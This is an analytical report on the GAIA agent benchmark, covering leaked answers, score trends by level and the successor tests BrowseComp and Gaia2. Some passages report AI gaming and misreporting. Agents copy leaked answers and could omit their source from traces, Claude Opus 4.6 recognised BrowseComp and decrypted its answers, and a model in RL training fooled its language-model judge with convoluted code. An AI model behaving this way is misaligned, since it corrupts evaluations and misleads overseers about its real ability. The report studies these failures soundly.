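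The Princeton researchers found leaks on GAIA with their own agents, but there is no general estimate of how often leaks happen. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team found eight cases on AssistantBench in which agents got the answer from Hugging Face or the preprint server arXiv, but it did not check its GAIA logs for such cases. The Leni researchers ran a script over 803 stored records to look for retrieved answers. That check covers only their own product, so it can't show how often other agents find GAIA's answers.

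### Which of GAIA's defences held

Mialon and colleagues withheld the test answers and expected the questions themselves to resist memorization and guessing. Each question requires a varied series of steps and a precise answer that was not on the web in plain text. Anyone could also check the reasoning trace, a written record of the steps.

The claim that the answers were not on the web in plain text held up worst. It stopped being true for the validation set once search engines could read the dataset page. GAIA had put those answers online, so the protection could last only as long as crawlers and users cooperated.

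Requiring a precise answer still protects against guessing. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice test with four options, but almost never on GAIA. Neither this requirement nor the varied steps protect against copying, because an agent that finds a leaked answer can skip the steps and submit an exact match.

Checking an agent's reasoning trace could catch copied answers, but the official leaderboard makes the trace optional. An agent could also leave the source of an answer out of its trace, so a reliable check would need the full log of its searches and the pages it opened.

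Withholding the test answers has worked best. None of the studies or user reports describes a leak of these answers, though developers can still learn something from repeated submissions. High scores have created a new risk, because a team whose system scores 93 percent has nearly all the correct answers in its logs. If the team published those logs, other agents could find the answers.

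## Why the hardest level held out longest

Faulty questions and leaked answers affect scores at every level of GAIA, but they don't explain why scores rose at different times on the three levels. GPT-4 with plugins answered no Level 3 questions in 2023. In December 2024, H2O.ai's agent led the hidden test set with 78 percent at Level 1 and only 41 percent at Level 3. By June 2026, CustomGPT.ai's entry had passed the human Level 3 score of 87.3 percent.

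Errors that build up over many steps probably explain most of the delay. Unreliable tools, ambiguous questions and how the GAIA team assigned the levels seem to have mattered less.

### Scores by level since 2023

All scores are in percent.

| Date | System | Split | Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | Both | One, with tools chosen by a person | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
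| Mar 2024 | Microsoft's agent team | Validation | Best run | 54.7 | 38.4 | 11.5 |
| Late 2024 | Langfun | Test | Best run | 58.1 | 51.6 | 25.0 |
| Dec 2024 | H2O.ai | Test | Vote over 3 | 78.5 | 64.8 | 40.8 |
| Feb 2025 | Deep research | Validation | Average of single attempts | 74.3 | 69.1 | 47.6 |
| Feb 2025 | Deep research | Validation | Vote over 64 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Mar 2025 | Manus | Validation | One | 86.5 | 70.1 | 57.7 |
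| Oct 2025 | JoyAgent | Validation | One | 86.8 | 77.9 | 42.3 |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai | Test | Best run | 97.85 | 91.82 | 87.76 or 89.80 |
| – | People | Both | One | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

The lower of CustomGPT.ai's two Level 3 scores comes from the copy of Hugging Face's leaderboard. The company itself reported the higher one, which is consistent with the overall score.

The number of attempts is easy to get wrong in tables like this one. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists OAgents, an open-source system, with a single-attempt average of 66.7 percent and level scores of 83.0, 74.4 and 53.9. But those level scores work out to 122 correct answers out of 165, or 73.9 percent, which is the system's score with three attempts. Lenovo's Lemon Agent, which scored above 90 percent on the test set, also tries each task three times, according to *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026).

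The next table shows when each level first passed 50 percent:

| | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | March 1, 2024 (Microsoft) | By October 2024 (Magentic-One and Omne) |
| Level 2 | Between late October 2024 and February 2, 2025 (H2O.ai) | Late 2024 (Langfun) |
| Level 3 | February 2, 2025, by vote (deep research); March 2025, in one attempt (Manus) | By April 2026 |

On the validation set, Level 3 scores passed 50 percent about a year after Level 1 scores did. Progress at Level 3 was slow at first. In January 2024, a GAIA co-author announced on Hugging Face that an agent named FRIDAY had passed 10 percent on the 26 Level 3 validation questions, which required three correct answers.

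Overall scores show that agents had passed 50 percent on Level 3 of the test set by April 2026. By then Steel.dev listed two entries at 92.36 percent, or 278 correct answers out of 301. Levels 1 and 2 have only 252 questions between them, so both systems must have answered at least 26 of the 49 Level 3 questions correctly. Some agent probably passed 50 percent on Level 3 earlier, during 2025.

It is harder to tell when systems first matched the human score. CustomGPT.ai's entry of June 3, 2026 matched it at all three levels of the test set, though only just at Level 2. A system that stayed below the human score at every level could get at most 274 test questions right, and four of the entries from April got more than that. Systems had therefore matched the human score on at least one level by April 2026, but the overall scores don't show which.

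None of the validation scores in the first table reaches the human rate at any level. In 2026, the self-editing system that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built on Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 154 validation questions correctly. A system that stayed below the human rate at every level could answer at most 149, so theirs must have reached that rate on at least one level.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The agent's chance of answering a question with n steps is then pⁿ. In percent:

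| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 77 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.97 | 86 | 74 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 90 | 82 |

An agent that is right 95 percent of the time at each step fails almost two thirds of questions with 20 steps. The table also shows why scores on long questions can stay low for years and then rise quickly. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 26 percentage points on five-step questions but only 11 on 20-step ones. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 18 points on five-step questions and 46 on 20-step ones.

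GAIA's scores allow a rough test of this idea. If typical questions at the three levels take 5, 10 and 20 steps, the Level 2 score should be the square of the Level 1 score, and the Level 3 score should be the fourth power of the Level 1 score.

| | Level 1 score | Level 2, predicted | Level 2, actual | Level 3, predicted | Level 3, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
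| Langfun, 2024 | 58.1 | 33.7 | 51.6 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| Deep research, single attempts | 74.3 | 55.2 | 69.1 | 30.5 | 47.6 |
| Manus | 86.5 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 56.0 | 57.7 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.85 | 95.7 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 87.8 or 89.8 |
| People | 93.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 77.7 | 87.3 |

The formula uses only the Level 1 score, but its predictions are surprisingly good for GPT-4 and Manus. Langfun and deep research did much better on the harder levels than the formula predicts. So did people, although their scores are slightly inflated because they cover only questions that at least one checker got right.

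Some of the close matches are probably luck. H2O.ai's Level 1 score on the test set predicts 62 percent on Level 2 and 38 percent on Level 3, close to its actual scores of 65 and 41. Its Level 1 score on the validation set predicts 46 and 21 percent, but the agent scored 67 and 42.

The step counts are also simplified. McKinney notes that a Level 3 question can take a person up to 50 steps. With 95 percent accuracy per step, an agent would answer 8 percent of questions that long. But an agent scores higher on questions of mixed lengths than it would if they all had the average length. If half of the questions took 10 steps and half took 30, the agent would score about 41 percent, compared with 36 percent if they all took 20.

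Questions of the same length also differ in difficulty. If an agent always solved some questions and always failed the others, its score would depend on how many of each there were, and length might hardly matter. Real agents fall between this extreme and the case the formula describes, which is one reason scores can fall more slowly from level to level than the formula predicts.

### Noticing and repairing errors

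The formula's least realistic assumption is that one wrong step ruins the answer. A person who opens the wrong clinical trial usually notices and goes back. Agents can do this too. In 2023, Mialon and colleagues already saw GPT-4 with plugins backtrack and reword its searches.

Suppose the agent makes errors at the same rate but notices and repairs a share r of them. Its chance of getting past each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 0.95, repairing half of the errors raises the score on 20-step questions from 36 to 60 percent, and repairing four out of five raises it to 82 percent. On five-step questions, repairing four out of five adds only 18 points, so better checking should help most at Level 3, where questions take the most steps.

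Many of the errors agents make do not seem to cause them to fail. TRAIL is a dataset of agent runs in which experts marked the errors. In 117 of these runs, Open Deep Research worked on GAIA questions. The counts in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) add up to 570 errors in those 117 runs, or almost five per run. The experts rated 270 as high-impact, 180 as medium and 120 as low.

That is 2.3 high-impact errors per run. If they occurred at random, only about 10 percent of runs would have none. But the 13 scores in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* for agents using Open Deep Research range from 19 to 63 percent. Either the agent often recovers from serious errors, or the errors are concentrated in runs that are already failing. Both are probably true, and both violate the assumption that steps are independent.

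Sashank (2025), in *Why Deep Research Agents Fail*, looks at the errors that agents don't recover from. Sashank's company, Atla, which sells tools for evaluating agents, ran Open Deep Research on text-only Level 1 questions. The agent failed about 40 percent of them. Annotators then went through the failed runs step by step, described each error and put it in a category:

- Planning errors were among the most common. Most often the agent skipped a necessary tool call, for example by not scrolling down a page to the part with the answer.
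- Reasoning errors were also common. They included faulty logic and made-up information about what a page contained.
- Some errors arose between agents, when one passed wrong information to another.
- About 10 percent fitted none of the categories.

A skipped tool call is hard to fix because nothing visibly goes wrong. A page that fails to load returns an error message, but a page the agent hasn't scrolled through looks much like one without the answer.

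The annotators also marked the point in each run after which the agent could no longer recover, and they usually chose exactly the same step. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So a failed run tends to have one identifiable step after which the agent can't recover, though it could evidently have recovered from the errors before it. This fits the compounding explanation fairly well.

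Atla then tested whether monitoring a run and stepping in could prevent these failures. People in this role raised the success rate from 58.6 to 78.6 percent, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini made almost no difference.

The 58.6 percent baseline in this experiment is odd, because Sashank describes the tasks as ones the agent had failed ten times out of ten, which should give a success rate near zero. The figure is close to the agent's success rate on all the text-only Level 1 questions, so the percentages probably cover that larger set. Even so, the result suggests that in mid-2025 people could spot errors in an agent's work that other models missed.

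Much of the design work on the leading systems of 2026 went into this problem, as with CustomGPT.ai's checks and backups. Lemon Agent limits how long a chain of steps can get by capping its main agent at 10 rounds and each sub-agent it hands work to at 20.

Neither design comes with a test that isolates its effect on Level 3, so better models may account for most of the improvement. In the simple formula, the per-step success rate p must rise from about 0.971 to 0.996 to match the increase from Manus's Level 1 score to CustomGPT.ai's. That raises the predicted Level 3 score from 56 to 92 percent. Better models and better checking would both raise p, so scores alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

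### Images, video and awkward web pages

A single unreliable tool can limit the score on a long question. In the question about fruit in a painting, the agent has to read the picture, identify an ocean liner and then find its breakfast menu. Hugging Face's *Beating GAIA* points out that some of these facts depend on others, so the agent must find them in the right order. If an agent reads the picture correctly 60 percent of the time and gets each of four other steps right 95 percent of the time, it will answer correctly only 49 percent of the time. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that to 60 percent.

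Questions with more steps are more likely to need at least one weak tool. In 2024 these included the tools for video, music and document layout. If weak tools were the main reason for low Level 3 scores, the gap between levels should mostly disappear on questions that need only text.

It doesn't. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists open models that other teams tested on the 103 text-only validation questions. Converted from percentages, they answered this many correctly:

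| Model | Level 1 (of 39) | Level 2 (of 52) | Level 3 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1-32B | 21 | 18 | 2 |
| WebThinker-32B | 22 | 26 | 2 |
| WebDancer-32B | 24 | 26 | 3 |
| WebShaper-32B | 27 | 26 | 2 |
| WebShaper-72B | 27 | 33 | 2 |

None of these questions requires images, audio or video, but the models still got only two or three of the 12 Level 3 questions right. The larger WebShaper model answered seven more Level 2 questions than the smaller one, but no more Level 3 questions. Twelve questions is a very small sample, but the pattern is the same for all five models.

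Awkward web pages could still be a cause, since text-only questions need browsing too. JD.com's experiments with search engines offer some evidence about web tools in general. The team ran the same agent with different engines and got these scores, in percent:

| Search engine | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 86.6 | 77.9 | 42.3 |
| DuckDuckGo | 81.1 | 73.3 | 42.3 |
| All three combined | 75.5 | 73.3 | 38.5 |
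| Bing | 62.3 | 64.0 | 34.6 |

Google's lead over Bing was 24 points at Level 1 but only eight points, or two questions, at Level 3. The team suspects Google did best because its search service could filter results by date, location and category. Combining the engines worked less well than using Google alone, perhaps because the extra results were distracting.

Better search therefore helped most on the easiest questions, so poor search is unlikely to be what held back Level 3 in particular. The result also counts against the compounding explanation, under which a rise from 62 to 87 percent at Level 1 should have raised Level 3 from about 15 to 56 percent. Something else seems to have limited JoyAgent on the 26 Level 3 questions.

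Changing the model had a similar effect. When JD.com replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its agent's Level 1 score rose from 66 to 83 percent, but the agent answered only one more Level 3 question correctly. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it got three more right.

Another agent from the same month did better than JoyAgent at Level 3. *ResearStudio* (2025) reports that its agent scored 61.5 percent there, or 16 of the 26 questions, compared with JoyAgent's 11. Its overall score was lower than JoyAgent's, at 70.9 percent, and its scores imply about 77 percent at Level 1. ResearStudio used GPT-4.1 to plan, o3 to carry out the steps, and separate models for images, video and audio. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell which part made the difference, and a gap of five questions could be partly luck.

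### Ambiguous questions at Level 3

Long questions are harder to write as well as to answer, and the GAIA team found flaws in more than half of the Level 3 drafts. It repaired or removed those drafts, but the remaining flaws are probably still more common at Level 3.

McKinney quotes a question that shows the difficulty. It starts from a 1959 list of US government standards for processed fruits and vegetables. The assistant must take the items marked as dehydrated in the dried and dehydrated section, then add the items in the frozen and chilled section that contain the whole name of the item and are not marked as chilled. It must then calculate the percentage of those standards that a newer version had replaced by August 2023.

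An assistant could read the rule about whole names in more than one way, and each reading might give a different set of standards. One standard too many or too few would usually change the percentage. The assistant must also look up the history of every standard on its list, which gives it many chances to make ordinary errors.

The 2026 scores suggest that ambiguous questions explain only a small share of the early failures on Level 3. CustomGPT.ai matched the reference answer on at least 43 of the 49 Level 3 test questions. Unless it had access to leaked answers or made some lucky guesses, at most six questions, or 12 percent, have reference answers that an agent can't match. Langfun missed 75 percent of the 49 questions in 2024, so most of its misses were on questions that a better agent could answer.

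Ambiguity may matter more on the validation set, where the *GAIA-Verified* audit found 27 defective questions. If they were spread across the levels in proportion to the flaws in the original drafts, about seven would be at Level 1, 13 or 14 at Level 2 and seven at Level 3. An agent that got only these questions wrong would score roughly 88, 84 and 74 percent on the three levels. The 14-point gap between Levels 1 and 3 would be about half of deep research's actual gap of 27. Even 14 points is probably an overestimate, since an agent will sometimes read an ambiguous question the way its author did.

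### Levels based on human steps

Mialon and colleagues based the levels on the steps and tools people used, and warned that AI systems might solve the questions differently. Steps are a reasonable measure of human effort, because the annotators took longer on questions with more steps. The number of different tools had a less clear effect on their time.

Human step counts are a less reliable measure of what is hard for a machine. A person needed eight steps for the acne trial question, while an agent might reach the trial registry with one search. But a person can quickly sort a table or read a chart and count it as one step or none, though the same task may be hard for an agent.

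*JoyAgent-JDGenie* argues that working with pictures and browsers is easy for people but hard for agents. JD.com's team therefore sorted the questions into four new levels, based on how often its own agent solved them. These levels may help find weak spots, but they can't explain why the agent fails, since its failures determine which questions go in the hardest group. The levels might also be different for another agent.

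When OpenAI tested deep research on its own set of expert tasks, it similarly found that the success rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to how many hours the task would take a person.

GAIA's levels still predict scores fairly well. Across the 23 runs on Princeton University's GAIA leaderboard, the average score was 51 percent at Level 1, 42 percent at Level 2 and 28 percent at Level 3. Level 3 had the lowest score in 21 of the 23 runs.

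One of the two exceptions was o4-mini on its low reasoning setting, which scored 53.85 percent at Level 3 and 51.16 percent at Level 2 using Princeton's Generalist Agent. The other was the Claude Opus 4 run that had probably gone wrong for technical reasons, which scored 30.77 percent at Level 3 and 27.91 percent at Level 2.

These exceptions are weak evidence against the order of the levels, because Level 3 has only 26 validation questions. For o4-mini, the standard error of the Level 3 score is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 26) = 0.098, or almost 10 points. The standard error of the difference between the two levels is about 11 points, four times the difference. Even if Level 3 were truly 15 points harder, errors of this size would reverse the order in roughly one run out of 12. Two reversals in 23 runs are therefore about as many as expected, though this estimate is rough because all the runs used the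 same questions.

The other o4-mini runs support the same conclusion. The model ran four times in total, with two scaffolds and two reasoning settings, and answered 14, 12, 11 and 7 of the Level 3 questions correctly. It averaged 42 percent at Level 3 and 51 percent at Level 2.

The agent with the highest overall score isn't necessarily the best at Level 3. Claude Opus 4 with high reasoning had the highest overall score in Princeton's table but got 11 Level 3 questions right, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning got 15.

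The best systems of 2026 have similar error rates at Levels 2 and 3. CustomGPT.ai reported that its own system had error rates of 8 percent at Level 2 and 10 percent at Level 3, and one more correct answer at Level 3 would have made them about equal.

### Two Level 1 questions that Magentic-One kept failing

Some Level 1 questions were difficult for strong agents. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied two Level 1 questions that Microsoft's Magentic-One consistently got wrong. The paper came out in April 2025, but it gives the top test score as about 35 percent, so the work probably dates from the fall of 2024, when Magentic-One was close to the top of the leaderboard.

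One question asks how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that season. A person can find the team's statistics, sort the table by walks and read off the number. Magentic-One's agents exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer.

Six researchers and graduate students read the record of the run and identified four main errors. They included these three:

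- The WebSurfer found the right page but misread the table.
- The Orchestrator's instructions were too vague and left out steps such as sorting the table.
- The agents tended to fall back on a famous player from the 1977 team instead of the right one.

Falling back on a famous player is a particularly bad error for a system that is supposed to check its own work, because the answer looks plausible. The player was on the team, and the number of at bats may well be correct for that player.

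The length of the exchange shows that the number of steps a person takes can be a poor measure of an agent's work. If each of the 71 messages had a 99 percent chance of being right, and any error ruined the answer, the agents would succeed only 49 percent of the time. Not every message is a real step, and agents can recover from some errors, but the question clearly took Magentic-One many more steps than it would take a person.

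The other question asks which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. Magentic-One used 90 messages and also got it wrong. The reference answer is Braintree and Honolulu. John Adams was born in Braintree, Massachusetts, but the house is now in Quincy. An agent that found the right house and gave its present location would get no credit, so the wording may partly explain the failure.

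Epperson and colleagues then asked eight other people with experience of language models to fix one of the two runs. The participants had a list of the known errors and a tool that let them return the agents to any earlier point, rewrite a message and continue the run. Most of their changes made instructions more detailed, simplified a task or altered the plan. After 30 minutes, only two of the eight had got the agents to give the exact answer.

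## Harder tests since GAIA: BrowseComp and Gaia2

By April 2026, eight systems had scored above 90 percent on GAIA's hidden questions, which made them hard to tell apart by score. Two newer tests each make part of GAIA harder. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, keeps the short, checkable answers but requires facts that are very hard to find. Gaia2, which Meta released in September 2025, gives the agent a simulated phone and tasks to complete with it.

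GAIA leaves out three things that real assistants have to deal with: taking actions that change something, such as sending a message or booking a cab, meeting deadlines, and handling unclear requests. Each GAIA question is supposed to contain everything needed for a single correct answer. BrowseComp leaves them out too and only makes the search longer. Gaia2 tests all three, although its tests of unclear requests are fairly easy.

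### Questions written backwards from the answer

People wrote each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions by starting with the answer, such as a person, a place or a thing. They then collected facts that together should fit nothing else, and asked what fits them all (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*).

One sample question, which Steel reprints on its BrowseComp tracker, asks for a fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, once got help from selfless ascetics, is known for his humor, and had a TV show between the 1960s and the 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer must be Plastic Man, a comic-book crook who reformed after monks took him in and whose cartoon series began in 1979. Confirming the clues takes a few minutes for someone who already has the name, but finding the name from the clues requires thinking of candidates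 and checking them one at a time.

Another sample question asks for a soccer match from the early 1990s with a Brazilian referee, four yellow cards, and four substitutions, one of them for an early injury. An agent can confirm the answer with one match report but may have to read hundreds to find it.

A writer who works backwards from an answer can easily check that it fits the clues, but can't easily rule out other answers. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series with one star from Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent over 30 years in law enforcement. Suppose there were 1,000 such series, and one in 10 fitted the first clue, one in 10 the second and one in 20 the third. If the clues were independent, about 1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.5 series would fit all three by chance, which would mean a 39 percent chance of at least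 one other valid answer.

The writers also screened out questions that another person could answer within ten minutes, or that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, or an early version of deep research could answer. People took about ten minutes on a typical Level 2 question in GAIA, so the screening against AI systems was probably stricter. It also partly explains the low scores at launch, because any system similar to those used for screening was bound to do badly.

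Most of the systems OpenAI tested at launch scored below 10 percent, and the best scored about 50 percent. Allabadi and colleagues show that a single search achieves little. They tested an open agent that turned each question into one search query, opened the top result and answered from that page. The agent, also named Open Deep Research but unrelated to Hugging Face's, got none of 60 BrowseComp questions right. Commercial systems from Anthropic and Google also got none right.

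The researchers then had the agent break each question into smaller ones, search repeatedly, and add new questions based on what it found. This agent got six of the 60 right. It got 12 right on a separate set of 60 that the researchers had used during development, so tuning on known questions can also inflate BrowseComp scores.

### BrowseComp from 50 to 92 percent

Deep research scored 51.5 percent, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. OpenAI's general o3 model scored 49.7 percent. The small difference suggests that a general model could soon match deep research without its special training in browsing, though the test setups may have differed.

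Wizwand also lists MiroThinker, the open search model, at 47.1 percent and GPT-5 at 54.9, although MiroThinker had scored higher than GPT-5 on GAIA's text-only questions. A small model trained to search could therefore match a frontier model on GAIA and still fall behind on longer searches.

OpenAI's later models rose quickly. The scores for GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 come from Steel, which takes them from OpenAI's announcements.

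| Model | Standard version (%) | Version with more computation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 77.9 (Pro) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 89.3 (Pro) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | 90.1 (Pro) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 92.2 (Ultra) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | – |

OpenAI's July 9 launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), confirms the 92.2 percent. The text credits the score to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results table lists Sol alone at 90.4 percent. The higher score belongs to Sol Ultra, a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default.

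OpenAI called this a new record, but the claim seems to depend on comparing a four-agent score with a single-agent one. OpenAI's table lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88 percent, which is its score with one agent. Steel notes that Anthropic reported 93.3 percent for Mythos 5 with several agents.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported BrowseComp scores of 91.5 percent for the new model and 90.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only 1.1 points on BrowseComp, but by about seven on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the standard error of a score near 92 percent is about 0.8 points, and these scores are too close to rank with confidence. Extra computation added 12 points to GPT-5.2's score but less than two to GPT-5.6's. BrowseComp scores are evidently close to their ceiling. A score of 92.2 percent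 leaves about 99 questions unsolved, and some of those probably have faulty or ambiguous answers.

The way a system handles a long search, for example by trimming old pages from the model's input, can matter as much as the model. Steel lists several models with two setups each:

| Model | First setup | Score (%) | Second setup | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Standard | 52.0 | With input management | 67.5 |
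| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | One attempt | 56.6 | "Heavy thinking" mode | 73.1 |
| Kimi K3 | No input management | 90.4 | Summarizes at 300,000 tokens | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One agent | 84.3 | Several agents | 88.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One agent | 88.0 | Several agents | 93.3 |

GLM-4.7 gained 15.5 points with no change to the model, almost as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The same method made little difference for Kimi K3, which can take in a million tokens.

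BrowseComp questions may suit this kind of effort better than GAIA's. A candidate answer has to fit every clue, so an agent can often tell when it has the wrong one and keep looking. On GAIA, an enrollment figure from the wrong clinical trial looks much like the right figure.

BrowseComp answers have leaked too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that they appear in research papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where an agent can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. High BrowseComp scores therefore call for the same caution as scores on GAIA's validation set.

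### A phone that changes while the agent works

Meta built Gaia2 on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and cabs. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes ten versions of the phone, each belonging to a different fictional user and holding 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of messages, contacts and other content. The agent can use 101 tools, such as one for sending an email. Mialon, the first author of the GAIA paper, also worked on Gaia2.

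A simulation solves some of GAIA's problems. Its contents don't change between tests, so a reference answer can't go out of date the way a web page can. The agent also can't stumble on a leaked answer during a task. But a language model wrote most of the content, and the apps' contents aren't always consistent. For example, a message may mention a photo that isn't on the phone.

The clock keeps running while the agent works, and every second the model spends thinking counts. Messages arrive and orders get canceled in the meantime. *ARE* (2025), the first paper on Gaia2, gives an example with two requests:

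1. The user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother.
2. The agent sends her a chat message and reports back.
3. The user asks the agent to pass the password on to the user's father as soon as it arrives.
4. The agent starts checking the chat app for her reply.
5. The mother replies by email instead.
6. The agent gets a notification, reads the email, forwards the password and tells the user.

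An agent that planned everything at step 4 and ignored the notification would keep looking in the wrong app.

The benchmark has 1,120 tasks, with 160 of each type:

| Type | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Making many changes in the right order | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger |
| Search | Combining facts from several apps | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
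| Ambiguity | Reporting requests that conflict or can't be met | Book yoga at 6 p.m. on six days, some of which may be taken |
| Adaptability | Changing the plan after a reply or cancellation | Arrange a property viewing, then rebook if the friend suggests another time |
| Time | Acting at the right moment | Ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one if nobody replies in three minutes |
| Noise | Coping with failing tools and irrelevant messages | An adaptability task with random tool errors |
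| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents | A search task in which separate agents control the contacts and chat apps |

The first five types contain 800 original tasks. For the other two, Meta selected 160 tasks and changed the conditions. Search is closest to the original GAIA, except that the agent searches a phone instead of the web.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the move from GAIA to Gaia2 as a shift from retrieval to agency, and praises Gaia2 for testing whether an agent asks for clarification. The ambiguity tasks are easier than this suggests, because Meta's guidelines required the user's request to include an instruction to report problems, such as "Ask me in case there are conflicts" in the yoga request. The agent should book the free days and report the conflict, which ends the task. It never has to decide for itself whether a question is worth the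 user's time, or use the user's reply.

### How Gaia2 checks actions

Gaia2 checks every change the agent makes, not just its final answer. For each task, human annotators recorded the smallest set of changes that completes it, such as sending an email or creating an event. The agent can read any amount of information without penalty, but its changes must match the annotators' list.

The checking program first counts how often the agent used each tool that changes something, and fails the agent if the counts differ from the list. It then tries to match each required change to one of the agent's:

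- Details such as the identity of the email being answered must match exactly.
- A language model judges whether freely worded text, such as the body of a message, means the same as the reference.
- The agent must make changes in the right order where one depends on another.
- If an action has a set time, the agent may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

In the cab example, an agent that waits exactly three minutes and then spends 40 seconds thinking will order the cab 15 seconds too late and fail.

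Froger and colleagues compared this program's judgments with human judgments of 450 runs. The two agreed 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the runs the program accepted were correct. A language model judging the runs by itself agreed with people 72 percent of the time, and only 53 percent of the runs it accepted were correct. Several GAIA studies used language models to grade short answers, but judging a whole series of actions is much harder.

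Gaia2's rules are strict in a different way from GAIA's. An agent fails if it sends the right text through the wrong messaging app, or if it creates a calendar event in the wrong place and then fixes it. Failing an agent for a mistake it later fixed is reasonable when the action affects other people, since deleting an event doesn't undo an invitation.

When Meta used the program to train a model by reinforcement learning, the model learned to put more and more complicated code into its answers, which led the language-model judge to accept wrong ones. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this.

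### Gaia2 scores by task type

Meta ran every model three times in the same simple agent loop. The table gives single-attempt scores in percent from Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
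| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 43.1 | 34.4 | 13.1 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
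| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

GPT-5 at its high setting did better on search than in any other category, so the skill that GAIA measures was already the most developed. Grok-4 did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro at search but completed fewer than 9 percent of the execution tasks, which shows how separate searching and acting can be.

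In the time column, GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 0, while the much older GPT-4o scored 5.8 percent. More reasoning made GPT-5 better at everything except deadlines and working with other agents. Froger and colleagues tested whether slowness was the cause by stopping the clock while the models were thinking. GPT-5's time score rose from 0 to 34.4 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7. GPT-5's overall score would have been 47 percent instead of 42.1. Both models still failed most of these tasks, so slowness was only part of the problem.

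Slowness may also explain why GPT-5 did worse at Agent2Agent with high reasoning than with low, since each exchange between agents adds more thinking time. Using a stronger model also helped, whether it was in charge or running the apps. On these tasks, a team using only the weaker Llama 4 Maverick scored 8.5 percent, a team using only Claude 4 Sonnet scored 29.3 percent, and the two mixed teams scored 16.2 and 18.3 percent. The paper's text and table differ on which mixed team got which score, but the stronger model helped in both roles either way.

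Meta's simple loop ran faster when it could make several tool calls at once, but its scores did not rise. A scaffold built for a particular model might help more. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, with the standard software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own.

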